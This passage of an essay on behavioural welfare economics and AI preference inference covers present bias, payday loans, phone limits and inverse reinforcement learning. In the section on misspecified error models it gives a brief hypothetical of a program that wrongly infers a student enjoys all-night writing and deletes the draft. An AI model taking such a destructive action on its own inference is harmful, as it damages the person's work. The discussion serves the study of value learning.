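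Sugden accepts part of this defense. He agrees that leaving options unranked when choices conflict requires no inner agent, and admits that his book was unfair to call this part of the method "rather unhelpful." He objects to the earlier step, in which Bernheim discards choices that rest on a misunderstanding. To say that a woman would have picked the red box if she had remembered what was in the yellow one, Bernheim has to reconstruct reasoning she didn't do. Sugden thinks this may be acceptable for boxes of fruit, but not for the experiments on compound interest.

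The researchers in that study used people's valuation of a payment stated as a plain sum as the standard for judging their valuation of the same payment described by an interest rate. Sugden compares the sum and the rate to two languages. Investment firms use both to describe their funds, and a person who can't translate between them hasn't necessarily misunderstood either. Someone without financial training may not value an investment by working out what it will pay and discounting that amount, so failing a test on compound interest doesn't prove that they had the wrong amount in mind.

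Bernheim replies that he needs to assume only that people care about how much money they pay now and how much they get later. He also suggests a test of whether the two descriptions deserve equal weight. People who see only the interest rate may be willing to pay to learn the final sum, while people who see the final sum may pay nothing to learn the rate. That result would be good evidence for his side, and it seems likely, since the money people can spend is the final $24, not the rate of 6 percent a day.

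Sugden is right that a test score doesn't show what a person was thinking when they chose. The experiments support him, because viewers who learned the rule for compound interest apparently didn't apply it to their choices. But an economist can ask a man how much he expects an investment to pay. If he says $19 and it will pay $24, he is wrong about a fact however his choice is described, and correcting him doesn't require an inner rational agent. The critique therefore gives Bernheim a reason to collect better evidence of misunderstanding, and it gives advocates of purification a reason to doubt that what they are looking for exists.

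### What a planner would have to know

Even if latent preferences exist, a planner may be unable to find them. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, who wrote *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), argue that planners lack the knowledge to correct people's biases. Apparent conflicts between preferences can usually be resolved in several ways, and Fumagalli quotes Rizzo and Whitman as saying that economists often have "no means of determining which of the conflicting preferences" are right.

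Rizzo and Whitman use saving as one of their main examples. Suppose a man takes $100 today rather than $110 next month, but would wait the extra month for the $110 if both payments were a year further off. A planner could make him consistent by treating him as patient in both cases or impatient in both. The first correction implies that he saves too little, and the second that he may be saving enough. His inconsistency supports both corrections equally. Rizzo and Whitman think the correct weighting of a choice's costs and benefits is "unavoidably subjective," so more data about his behavior might not show which correction is right.

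Fumagalli answers that these critics exaggerate the problem, since most people's choices are not chaotic and economists can combine several kinds of evidence, such as eye-tracking and factual questions. When the amount someone will pay varies with how the choice is framed, economists can still give a range of amounts.

The last point is sound, but accepting it means granting much of what Rizzo and Whitman argue. A planner who has only a range for the value of a mug can't tell an owner who refuses $5 that she is making a mistake. With saving, a small change in the weight given to the future can greatly change the recommended contribution, so the range may include most of the policies under discussion. Rizzo and Whitman's argument is weakest where an error concerns a plain fact, such as which of two electricity contracts is cheaper.

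### Ranking opportunities instead of outcomes

Sugden wants economists to stop ranking outcomes on people's behalf. Under his opportunity criterion, a person gains when they keep all the options they had and get at least one more.

A cafeteria that adds soup to its cake and fruit therefore gives Joe more opportunity, even if his choice among the three will depend on the display. Nobody has to know what he truly prefers to reach this conclusion. But the criterion doesn't rank a menu of cake and soup against a menu of fruit and soup, because neither contains the other. It also doesn't help the director arrange the counter, since moving the cake changes no one's options.

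Sugden explains the appeal of the criterion with a 30-year-old choosing a pension. She can want a larger pension without knowing whether at 75 she will spend it on a cruise, care or a home for stray dogs. A financial adviser can recommend the larger pension without judging what will matter in her life. Sugden sees himself as that kind of adviser. He addresses citizens who are deciding which institutions serve their interests, rather than a planner who wants to do them good. He therefore doesn't offer opportunity as a measure of how well a life goes. In his account, opportunity comes before welfare because people use it to pursue whatever matters to them.

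This view still allows for correcting errors that the people who make them agree are errors. Most of us would admit that we don't read all the small print when we renew our insurance, so we might welcome a regulator who makes companies display the important clauses. Sugden contrasts this with fuel-economy rules for carmakers, which Sunstein supports on the ground that buyers pay too little attention to fuel costs even when a label states them. Sugden asks whether buyers themselves believe this. If they don't, he thinks, one can't justify the rules to them as a service they would want.

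As Sugden roughly paraphrases it, Sunstein's general answer is that such errors and their costs are too obvious to need defining. That is fair for a customer who switches electricity supplier to save money and ends up paying more. It is less convincing for cars, because people who choose a model that uses more fuel may want its size or power.

The criterion becomes harder to apply when one person's options depend on what others do. In a market, your options are everything you can get by trading at current prices, and other people's purchases can raise those prices. Sugden therefore adds a criterion for groups. Any exchange that the members of a group could make among themselves must either be possible already under their existing opportunities or give at least one member something clearly worse than an option that member already has. Every competitive market equilibrium meets this condition.

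Bernheim objected that an economy either meets the condition or doesn't, so the condition can't be used to compare two economies that both fail it. In response, Sugden sketched a way to measure partial success. By this measure, opening trade between two separate economies increases opportunity overall, even if price changes leave some individuals with fewer options. Those individuals could reasonably ask why they should accept the measure, given that Sugden addresses his advice to each citizen.

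*The view from manywhere*, which Lecouteux co-wrote, proposes another alternative to measuring welfare. It focuses on a person's ability to confront their own differing judgments about what their welfare consists of, rather than on how well off they are. For Joe, this would mean helping him consider together what he thinks at the counter and at the mirror, which adding soup to the menu wouldn't do.

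### People who want fewer options

Not everyone wants a larger menu. When the researchers in Amsterdam let people choose their snacks again, most of those who had ordered fruit gave it up. The opportunity criterion counts this second choice as a gain for everyone. That would include an employee who had ordered fruit so that she would have nothing else at five o'clock, even though being offered the other snacks again would defeat the purpose of her order.

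Sugden could let her commit herself at lunchtime by choosing a snack service that brings only what she ordered over one that brings the full tray. This gives her one more option at lunchtime, but if she uses it, she has fewer at five o'clock. We can't determine whether this is an improvement by counting options. We would have to decide whether her wishes at lunchtime should prevail over her later ones, and Sugden designed the criterion so that economists wouldn't have to make such decisions.

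In an example Sugden adapts from two of his commentators, people in a small German town wish they could stay away from a new hypermarket because they fear what it will do to their tastes, but they can't resist its range and low prices. They might want to restrict their own future options. Sugden admits that his book offers little on such people beyond "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common they are. He also concedes that it doesn't cover the possibility that the hypermarket changes its customers' tastes and that those tastes then spread to neighbors who never shop there.

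How much this matters depends partly on how many people want to bind themselves and how strongly they want to. If few do, the criterion is a reasonable guide for institutions that serve millions of strangers. It is still a poor guide for someone who has to act for a person they know asked for the fruit because she expected to want the chocolate.

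## Whether behavior alone can separate a mistake from a preference

An analyst who knew everything a person would ever choose might still be unable to tell which choices were mistakes. Bernheim illustrates this with a rule that gives each option two scores, *s* and *u*. The person picks the option with the highest *s* among those whose *u* reaches a threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 5 and that a woman is offered these snacks:

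| | *s* | *u* |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 4 | 9 |
| Chocolate | 7 | 6 |
| Pear | 9 | 2 |

The apple and the chocolate reach the threshold, and the chocolate has the higher *s*, so the woman takes the chocolate. Three characters in Bernheim's story accept this rule but disagree about what it means. Norman thinks *s* measures how much a snack stands out and *u* measures how good it is for her. If so, she takes the most eye-catching snack that is good enough, and would be better off with the apple. Norma thinks *u* measures how much a snack stands out and *s* measures how good it is for her. If so, the woman takes the best of the snacks she notices, and would be better off with the pear, which she overlooked. Their daughter Felicity thinks *s* and *u* are both preferences, which the woman struggles to reconcile, so there may be no single best snack for her.

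All three make the same predictions about what she will choose, so more observations of her choices can't show which is right. Norman could look at reports of happiness instead, and he would have a good case if they rose with *u* but not with *s*. Bernheim expects them to rise with both, because attractive options also tend to stand out.

The same dispute arises over a standard model of saving and procrastination, in which people discount the future at a steady rate but give extra weight to the present. Economists often call this extra weight "present bias" and leave it out when they measure welfare. Bernheim points out that the model is equally consistent with the view that happiness comes from living in the moment and that people over-intellectualize when they plan ahead.

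### Five explanations of the same two orders

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers what someone wants from what they do. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. Applying the person's decision procedure *p* to *R* gives their behavior *π*, which specifies what they do in every situation:

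> *p*(*R*) = *π*

An assistant trying to learn a person's reward function *R* can observe their behavior *π* but doesn't know their decision procedure *p*. The woman ordering food for a meeting chooses fruit when asked after lunch and chocolate when asked at five o'clock. Each row of the table gives a reward function and a decision procedure that together produce these two orders.

| Rewards after lunch (fruit, chocolate) | Rewards at five (fruit, chocolate) | Decision procedure | What would be best for her |
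|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always takes the higher reward | Whatever she orders |
| −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always takes the lower reward | The opposite of what she orders |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Orders fruit after lunch and chocolate at five, whatever the rewards | Either |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher reward after lunch and the lower one at five | Fruit |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Takes the lower reward after lunch and the higher one at five | Chocolate |

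A doctor who thinks hunger leads people to make mistakes would pick the fourth row. Someone who thinks people can't imagine being hungry when they have just eaten would pick the fifth, at least if the meeting is late in the afternoon. The first three rows fit her behavior just as well, though they look silly.

The theorem is that for any behavior *π* and any reward function *R*, there is a decision procedure *p* with *p*(*R*) = *π*. The proof is to choose a *p* that ignores the rewards and always produces *π*. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

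An assistant that guesses a person's preferences wrongly can serve her badly. We can measure its failure by how far it falls short of the best it could have done for her. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits her behavior makes this shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling all the rewards, for instance, doesn't change what a person prefers. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, even an observer who knows the decision procedure can recover rewards only up to a term that depends on the person's situation. If a person gained a bonus for entering a room and lost it on leaving, their behavior wouldn't change. Watching a rational person in enough different environments can remove this kind of uncertainty, but not the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because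 they already assume that the assistant knows what the person would do in every situation.

They also assume that a person has a reward function, but Infante and colleagues would say that many people don't have one. The theorem is therefore a problem for preference purification even if people do have hidden preferences.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists usually reject far-fetched explanations in favor of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the true one.

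Suppose the shortest program for the woman's true rewards and true decision procedure has 1,000 lines. By running it, we can find out what she does in any situation. With a few more lines, we can define a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and a procedure that picks the highest reward. This is the explanation in the first row of the table, and it needs only slightly more than 1,000 lines. The explanations in the second and third rows are just as easy to build. So the true explanation can never be much simpler than these three, though it could be much more complicated.

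If we also reverse the sign of every reward in any explanation, and have the procedure reverse the signs back before it chooses, the behavior stays the same. This adds only a few characters to the explanation, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complicated than the silly ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay, and why the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their minds. These are good reasons to expect a long program, but human behavior is complicated too, and the true explanation might be the shortest way to produce it. Even then, it would be only a few lines shorter than the silly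 ones. That difference could disappear in another programming language, and the mirror image would still be about as short as the true explanation.

The result requires a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the single character "0", but they would have to know that explanation already. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much, because the explanation in which she is indifferent runs as fast as any program that reproduces her behavior. With one extra assumption, the same is true of the other two explanations.

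### Predicting people perfectly is not enough

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, made a related argument in 2015 in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, a computer has unlimited processing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

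An assistant with a perfectly accurate model of the woman's behavior would order fruit after lunch and chocolate at five, just as she does. To do better than she does, it needs to know which parts of her behavior to copy and which to correct, and the model's accuracy doesn't help it decide. For this reason, Christiano calls the model of error "the main affair."

The models of error in use at the time mostly treated people as rational but a little random. That can be good enough for a narrow task such as driving, where people do roughly what they mean to do. Christiano doubted such models would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thought cognitive science might one day show that the question of what a person really wants was never well defined, much as Infante and colleagues suspect.

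### An attempt to learn biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the decision procedure from behavior instead of having researchers specify it. They simulated agents moving around small grids where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents chose perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave too much weight to the present, or were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a version that made random errors. Each experiment used 8,000 examples of behavior. The researchers then measured how much of the possible reward an agent could collect by pursuing the rewards inferred from this behavior.

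| How the program treated the agents | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that they choose perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed that they choose well, with random errors | 79.7% |
| Learned the procedure from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the procedure and the rewards together, starting from perfect choice | 86.4% |
| Learned both together, without that starting point | 2.6% |

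Learning the biases helped, but only when the researchers gave the program some of the agents' rewards or started it from the assumption that the agents chose well. Without either, the inferred rewards were almost worthless. Yet the version without help predicted behavior best. For agents that chose perfectly, it predicted 72.4 percent of moves correctly on new grids, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started from perfect choice. Christiano's argument would lead us to expect this.

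The network also made mistakes of its own. An exact calculation that wrongly assumed perfect choice beat the learned procedures for every biased agent that made no random errors, but it did very badly with some agents that did make them. Better networks should narrow the gap, but they would still need help to find the right rewards. The experiments also involved no real people, and each agent had the same bias in every task, which is unlikely to be true of a person.

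### When the model of human error is slightly wrong

If we have to assume a model of human error, it matters how much harm a wrong one does. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who underestimates the work a paper requires. The student expects it to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A program that instead attributes the delay to an excessive taste for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

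*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reviews theoretical results on errors in models of behavior. In 2022, Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong model almost always leads to wrong inferred rewards. A more worrying result, from 2023, is that when actions can vary continuously, as in steering a car, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes training a program on behavior for which the rewards are already known. This avoids the need for an explicit model of people's mistakes, but someone has to know what the people in the training examples wanted.

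*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people whose behavior would make perfect sense if they wanted something slightly different, perhaps because they are a little confused about the goal. In that case, the error in the learned reward stays limited. But the observer has to assume that the confusion is small, so one who doesn't know whether hunger slightly distorts the woman's judgment or reverses it can't rely on this result.

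Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show that choices can hide even misperceptions of fact. In their model, a user repeatedly picks from several options and learns from whether each pick succeeds, but an observer sees only the picks. Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal on 80 percent of visits and another on 40 percent. A user who fails to notice half of the good meals will come to believe that the rates are 40 and 20 percent. A second user who starts with the same expectations, perceives every meal correctly, and eats at restaurants where those are the true rates will produce the same pattern of visits, so the observer cannot tell which user is biased, however long they watch.

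The observer can learn more by intervening, but only about some biases. People with confirmation bias discount results that contradict what they expect. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect strong confirmation bias by making a user's favorite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives up on the option, while a biased one discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. But the test cannot detect the bias of the diner who overlooks good meals, because that diner notices bad ones just as an unbiased diner would. An assistant would therefore need to know which bias to look for and might have to arrange several bad meals to detect it, so asking the diner about the food would usually be easier.

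### Adding assumptions about what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method for inferring what people want needs "normative assumptions," meaning assumptions about people's wants or rationality that observation can't supply. One such assumption, that people mostly act sensibly, rules out the woman who always takes what she likes least. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, starting from a similar assumption raised the result from 2.6 to 86.4 percent.

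The rule of preferring explanations with fewer mistakes doesn't settle what to order for the meeting, because she chooses well half the time under both the doctor's explanation and its rival. In the first row of the table she always chooses well, so an analyst who follows the rule should conclude that she makes no mistakes and that her wants depend on the hour. To rule out that conclusion, the analyst has to assume that the hour of ordering doesn't matter to her welfare, as Bernheim and Rangel do when they treat it as a frame. The analyst then needs another assumption to decide which of the two orders is the mistake.

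Even economists who assume that people never make mistakes need assumptions that go beyond observed choices. *Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) argues that choices alone can't show which situations are good for people, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational choosers. For example, someone might be happier if there were no candy in the house but feel like a weakling for getting rid of it. This person never gets rid of the candy, and so behaves just like someone who enjoys having it around. Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming that how good an outcome is doesn't depend on what else was available.

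Kőszegi and Rabin still prefer explanations that are psychologically plausible and that predict behavior in other situations. By these criteria, the gambler's fallacy is a better explanation than a taste for betting on tails after heads. The criteria don't settle what explains the snack orders, because weak self-control and a failure to imagine hunger are both plausible and both apply to many other situations.

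### Looking beyond choices

Another response is to look at how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have concluded that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the two cards. Her action is the same in both cases, even though her goals are opposite.

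If Alice were a computer program, we might find the answer in her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behavior and call if it was below one half. This works only if a variable labeled as the chance of winning represents that chance, and nothing in a human brain is labeled. In practice, we could watch how Alice plays when she knows what Bob has. That would probably convince us, but only because we would already be assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

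Reports of happiness can sometimes answer a practical question without settling whether a choice was a mistake. Suppose a man always chooses chocolate over fruit when both are available, but is happier on days when there is only fruit. We can't observe whether he would have been happier taking the fruit on a day when he could have had either. Kőszegi and Rabin think this hardly matters to welfare economics, since we already know which situation is better for him. That helps someone stocking a cafeteria, as long as the reports are reliable. In a laboratory experiment on sharing money and in surveys about important economic decisions, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) found that methods based on choice mismeasured welfare, because people's preferences depended on which options were available. But they also found that happiness and satisfaction were not enough to measure welfare, and they propose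 combining both kinds of evidence.

Asking people what they believed is more useful for mistakes of fact, as with the man who expects an investment to pay $19 when it will pay $24. His answer is also behavior, so the theorem applies to it too, and we have to assume that he means what he says. Few people would object to that assumption, and it lets us check his belief against the facts. But we cannot learn from his answer how much weight he should give to the future.

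### Relying on what people already regard as mistakes

People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational. An AI system might learn these assumptions from people instead of having programmers write them down.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic version of this idea. In the optimistic one, programmers label a few examples of biases and preferences, and these let the system interpret everything people have written on the subject, from psychology papers to novels. Without the labels, the system could treat all this writing as mere behavior, as we might treat a dishonest politician's speech as an attempt to win votes rather than as information.

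In the pessimistic version, biases and preferences are too similar to tell apart from a few examples. When a high number on a card makes someone pay more for a bottle of wine, psychologists call it anchoring, a bias, but when an elegant label has the same effect on that person, we may call it taste. The number and the label are both features of the situation that raise what the person will pay, and a system that had learned to tell biases from preferences in familiar cases might misclassify new ones.

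Language models are now trained on much of what people have written about mistakes, which makes the optimistic version more plausible than it was in 2020. Developers often train these models on people's judgments of which answers are better, and those judgments can be biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a language model to identify judgments that are likely to be biased, then treats them as less rational during training. The learned rewards improved even though the model detected bias imperfectly. The paper also warns of paternalism, since a language model is overruling what people explicitly said.

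This is encouraging for errors that most people would recognize. It is less helpful where people disagree, because a language model's training data will include both the doctor's view of the hungry order and the opposite view. The model may be able to identify which view is more popular, but the popular view could still be wrong for this woman.

Learning more about her helps only if the new information bears on whether fruit or chocolate is better for her. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on what a system can learn from records of someone's life. Suppose she would produce the same records whichever was better for her. If a system that sees only those records recommends fruit with probability 0.7, it can recommend chocolate with probability at most 0.3, so it will be wrong at least 70 percent of the time if chocolate is better. No system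 can get its error rate below one half in both cases, however long the records are. Ten years of fruit orders after lunch and chocolate orders at five would not help the assistant tell which is better for her. One diary entry explaining that she orders fruit early because she doesn't trust herself later would help much more, if the assistant can assume that she would still agree with it at five o'clock.

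## Which judgment counts when a person disagrees with themselves

A diary entry records what the woman thinks when she plans ahead, but at five o'clock she may disagree with it. The assistant could follow her plan, follow what she wants when she is hungry, or disregard both and go by which snack she will enjoy more. Economists have argued about these options mainly in cases of saving, borrowing and putting off work, where people often plan one thing and then do another.

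### A task that looks worthwhile only in advance

The usual model of this behavior, which the economist David Laibson popularized in 1997, has two parameters. Each extra period of delay multiplies the weight a person gives to an outcome by *δ*. Everything that lies in the future, however near or far, also loses weight by the factor *β*. At time *t*, the person tries to maximize

> *u*(*c*ₜ) + *β*[*δu*(*c*ₜ₊₁) + *δ*²*u*(*c*ₜ₊₂) + …],

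where *u*(*c*ₜ) is the benefit or cost that arrives at time *t*. If *β* is 1, people carry out their plans unless they learn something new. If *β* is below 1, they have a present bias.

Suppose that *β* is 0.6 and *δ* is 1, so all that matters about timing is whether something happens now or later. A task requires 10 units of effort from a man today and gives him a benefit of 14 tomorrow.

| How he or an economist counts it | Effort today | Benefit tomorrow | Total |
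|---|---|---|---|
| The man yesterday, when planning | −6 | 8.4 | +2.4 |
| The man today | −10 | 8.4 | −1.6 |
| The long-run criterion | −10 | 14 | +4 |

Yesterday, both the effort and the benefit were in the future, so he counted each at 60 percent and planned to do the task. Today he counts the effort in full but still counts the benefit at only 60 percent, so he refuses.

Many economists judge such cases by the long-run criterion, which keeps *δ* and drops *β*. By that standard, the task is worth 4 and today's refusal is a mistake. One argument for it is that the man would have approved of the task on any earlier day and objects only on the day he has to do it. But this is a form of majority rule, and Bernheim and Rangel note that if people mostly face such decisions when it is time to act, most of their judgments could favor the short-run view.

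Bernheim's objection, that people may instead overthink their plans, also applies to this man. Today's total of −1.6 would then be correct, and his mistake would have been yesterday, when he counted the effort as only 6 because work is easy to take on when it is a day away. Bernheim adds that, according to popular wisdom, people on their deathbeds wish they had worked less, and wonders whether the criterion reflects "successful workaholics believing that everyone else ought to be more like them." Deathbed regret is no better evidence of a mistake than any other regret, but the objection requires only that a second reading of the man's choices make sense, and this one does.

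Bernheim and Rangel point out that asking the man beforehand which choice should count doesn't help, because he would again be looking at the task from a distance, as he was when he made his plan.

### What follows if both choices count

If an analyst keeps both choices, P\* does not rank the task against the refusal, since the man picks each over the other on some occasion. More generally, Bernheim and Rangel found that P\* can rank surprisingly little for people who fit this model and correctly foresee what they will do later.

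Imagine that the same man can have a treat worth 100 today, or wait for one worth 165 tomorrow, 272 on the third day or 449 on the fourth. If he could commit himself today, he would wait for the last one, which he now values at 269. Since he can't, he works out what he would do on each later day:

- On the third day he would take the 272, because he would value the 449 a day later at only 269.
- On the second day he would therefore expect to get 272 by waiting. He would value that at 163, so he would take the 165.
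- Today he therefore expects to get 165 by waiting. He values that at 99, so he takes the 100.

He ends up with 100 although 449 was available, so P\* can't rank the larger treat above the smaller one. P\* ranks a later treat above 100 today only if the treat is worth more than 100 after the analyst multiplies its value by 0.6 for each day of waiting. A treat three days away has to be worth more than 463, and one ten days away more than 16,500. The method therefore offers little guidance on saving for retirement.

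Bernheim and Rangel also tried leaving out decisions that people make in stages and keeping only those that settle everything at once. For a person spreading a budget over many periods, the best plan is then the one they would choose at the start. If the first period is short, this comes close to the long-run criterion. But this plan counts as best because a person in the tenth year can no longer choose what to consume in the first, so no later choice can contradict the original ranking of whole plans. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge this gap in the evidence, which doesn't show that people are wiser at the start. The approach also doesn't help with the man's task, because he could decide about it yesterday and can decide again today.

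### Changing one's mind after learning something

So far, only the date has changed between the plan and the choice. Real people also learn things in the meantime, such as how hungry or busy they are. *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that this makes it very hard to prove present bias from changes of mind, using the snack experiment in Amsterdam as an example.

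Suppose that on the day of delivery, each employee has an 80 percent chance of preferring chocolate by 1 unit and a 20 percent chance of feeling so full of rich food that they prefer fruit by 5 units. Employees who don't yet know how they will feel should order fruit, because it is better on average by 0.2 units (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1). If 38 percent of employees don't know and the rest do, about half of all employees will order fruit in advance, but only 20 percent will choose it on the day. About 30 percent of all employees will switch from fruit to chocolate, and nobody will switch the other way. This pattern looks like a lapse of self-control, but the employees' preferences are consistent, and they switch only because they have learned how they feel.

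Strack and Taubinsky prove that with two options, a researcher can reject consistency only if people who prefer one option in advance always prefer the other when the time comes. The same holds for longer lists of options if people have a favorite and like options less the further they are from it. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind that found a complete reversal. In the Amsterdam experiment, about three in ten of those who had ordered fruit still chose it.

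The problem also affects attempts to measure *β*. In another of their examples, people plan to do half of a job in the first of two periods, but on average do only 45 percent of it then. Depending on what the analyst assumes about how the effort grows and what people learn along the way, the same data imply a *β* of 0.15, an enormous bias toward the present, or 8.17, an enormous bias toward the future.

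Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that researchers can detect inconsistency if people can put a price on their preferences. Suppose each unit in the snack example is worth a dollar. The employees who don't know how they will feel would pay 20 cents in advance to get fruit instead of chocolate. On the day, four in five would pay $1 for chocolate and one in five would pay $5 for fruit, which again averages to 20 cents in favor of fruit. If the average had moved toward chocolate, new information could not explain it. This test works only if the money is worth the same to people on both dates, which may be true of money that arrives far in the future. A planner who finds a true inconsistency this way still has to decide between the plan and the later choice.

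### Addiction as a special case

Economists who favor the long-run criterion sometimes ask Bernheim whether he denies that drug addiction is a problem. He doesn't deny it, but he thinks the case against an addict's choices comes from evidence about drugs and doesn't extend to everyone who fails to follow a plan.

Bernheim and Rangel presented that evidence in 2004. One system in the brain learns which cues, such as a place or a smell, tend to come before a reward. Repeated use of an addictive drug makes this system malfunction, so it overestimates the reward that will follow those cues. A person who takes the drug around those cues is acting on a faulty forecast. Bernheim and Rangel therefore set that choice aside and rely on choices made away from the cues, such as a commitment made in advance. They don't need to assume that plans are generally better than impulses. Someone who wants chocolate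 at five o'clock may just be hungry, and nobody has shown that hunger distorts the brain's forecasts the way an addictive drug does.

Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains that brain measurements can distinguish between models that predict the same choices but different brain activity. They can also identify the moments when a cue influences someone, which people recall poorly later. But Zhu argues that no measurement can determine the standard of welfare. In the case of addiction, brain research supports the claim that the forecast is faulty, but it cannot establish the principle that faulty forecasts disqualify a choice.

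### Limits on phone use

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, use "addiction" more broadly to mean a combination of habit formation, where using something now makes people want it more later, and self-control problems, where people use more of it than they would have chosen in advance. Neither requires a malfunction in the brain.

In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Independently, they gave another random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not immediately override it.

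The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. This group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which suggests habit formation. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. They were optional, but 78 percent of people with the tool set limits that restricted their use and kept using them through the final weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

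This is better evidence of a conflict within a person than a change of mind about a snack is. These people paid to restrict their options, whereas people who only expected to learn more about what they wanted would normally pay to keep their options open. Some may have set limits to please the researchers or because the surveys encouraged them to, but those motives are a less plausible explanation for keeping the limits for 12 weeks. Participants also predicted their behavior fairly well. The control group underestimated its future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent.

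Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 percent of the total. This is more than twice the direct effect of the limits because, in the model, each extra minute today also strengthens the habit. In a later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They estimate an average loss of $4.62 per person over three weeks.

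These figures measure overuse against what people would choose in advance, so they depend on the assumption that the advance choice is right. People's decisions to keep their limits can't confirm this, because a limit set today applied only from tomorrow, so those decisions were also made in advance. Someone who thinks people undervalue an evening of idle scrolling when they plan their week could accept all the data and still conclude that setting the limits was the mistake.

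People's feelings hardly changed here, so they do little to settle which judgment should count. The payments improved an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. The smaller improvement from the limits could be due to chance. Neither treatment clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, though people had reduced their use for at most six weeks.

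### Borrowers who know they will borrow again

Payday loans are small loans that fall due on the borrower's next payday. Marginal Revolution's *Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers* (2021) reports that a typical one costs $15 per $100 for two weeks, an annual rate of 391 percent. It also reports that in 2011 and 2012, borrowers took out another loan within 30 days in more than 80 percent of cases. Critics say the loans trap people who expect to repay quickly and then can't. If so, borrowers are mistaken about a fact, namely their own future behavior.

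In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) worked with a large lender to test whether borrowers could predict their own future borrowing. J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions* describes the sample as 1,205 borrowers at 41 lending centers in Indiana. The researchers asked people how likely they were to borrow again and compared the answers with what happened. The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated their future borrowing. The other three quarters were right on average, which differed sharply from what the 103 experts surveyed by the researchers had predicted.

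Allcott, Kim and colleagues also measured how much borrowers would pay for an incentive to avoid borrowing in the future. Suppose a woman will receive $100 if she stays out of debt for a while, and thinks that with this reward she has a 60 percent chance of succeeding. The offer should be worth at most $60 to her, and less if staying out of debt means doing without things she wants. If she would still choose the offer over $70 in cash, she must value being pushed to avoid debt. The researchers found that borrowers would pay a significant premium of this kind, which implies that they see themselves as inconsistent.

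Bernheim's test for mistakes can help the inexperienced borrowers, who hold a false belief that someone could correct. It helps the experienced ones less. They mostly know that they will borrow again, wish they wouldn't, and do it anyway, so better information would not resolve the conflict.

In the researchers' model, banning payday loans makes borrowers worse off than existing regulation does. Limits on repeat borrowing might make them better off by getting them to repay faster, in line with their long-run preferences. The finding against a ban is stronger because a ban fails even by the long-run criterion, the standard most favorable to restraint. Someone who gives more weight to what borrowers want when they take out the loan would like a ban even less, but might also reject the limits.

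### Judging by how people feel

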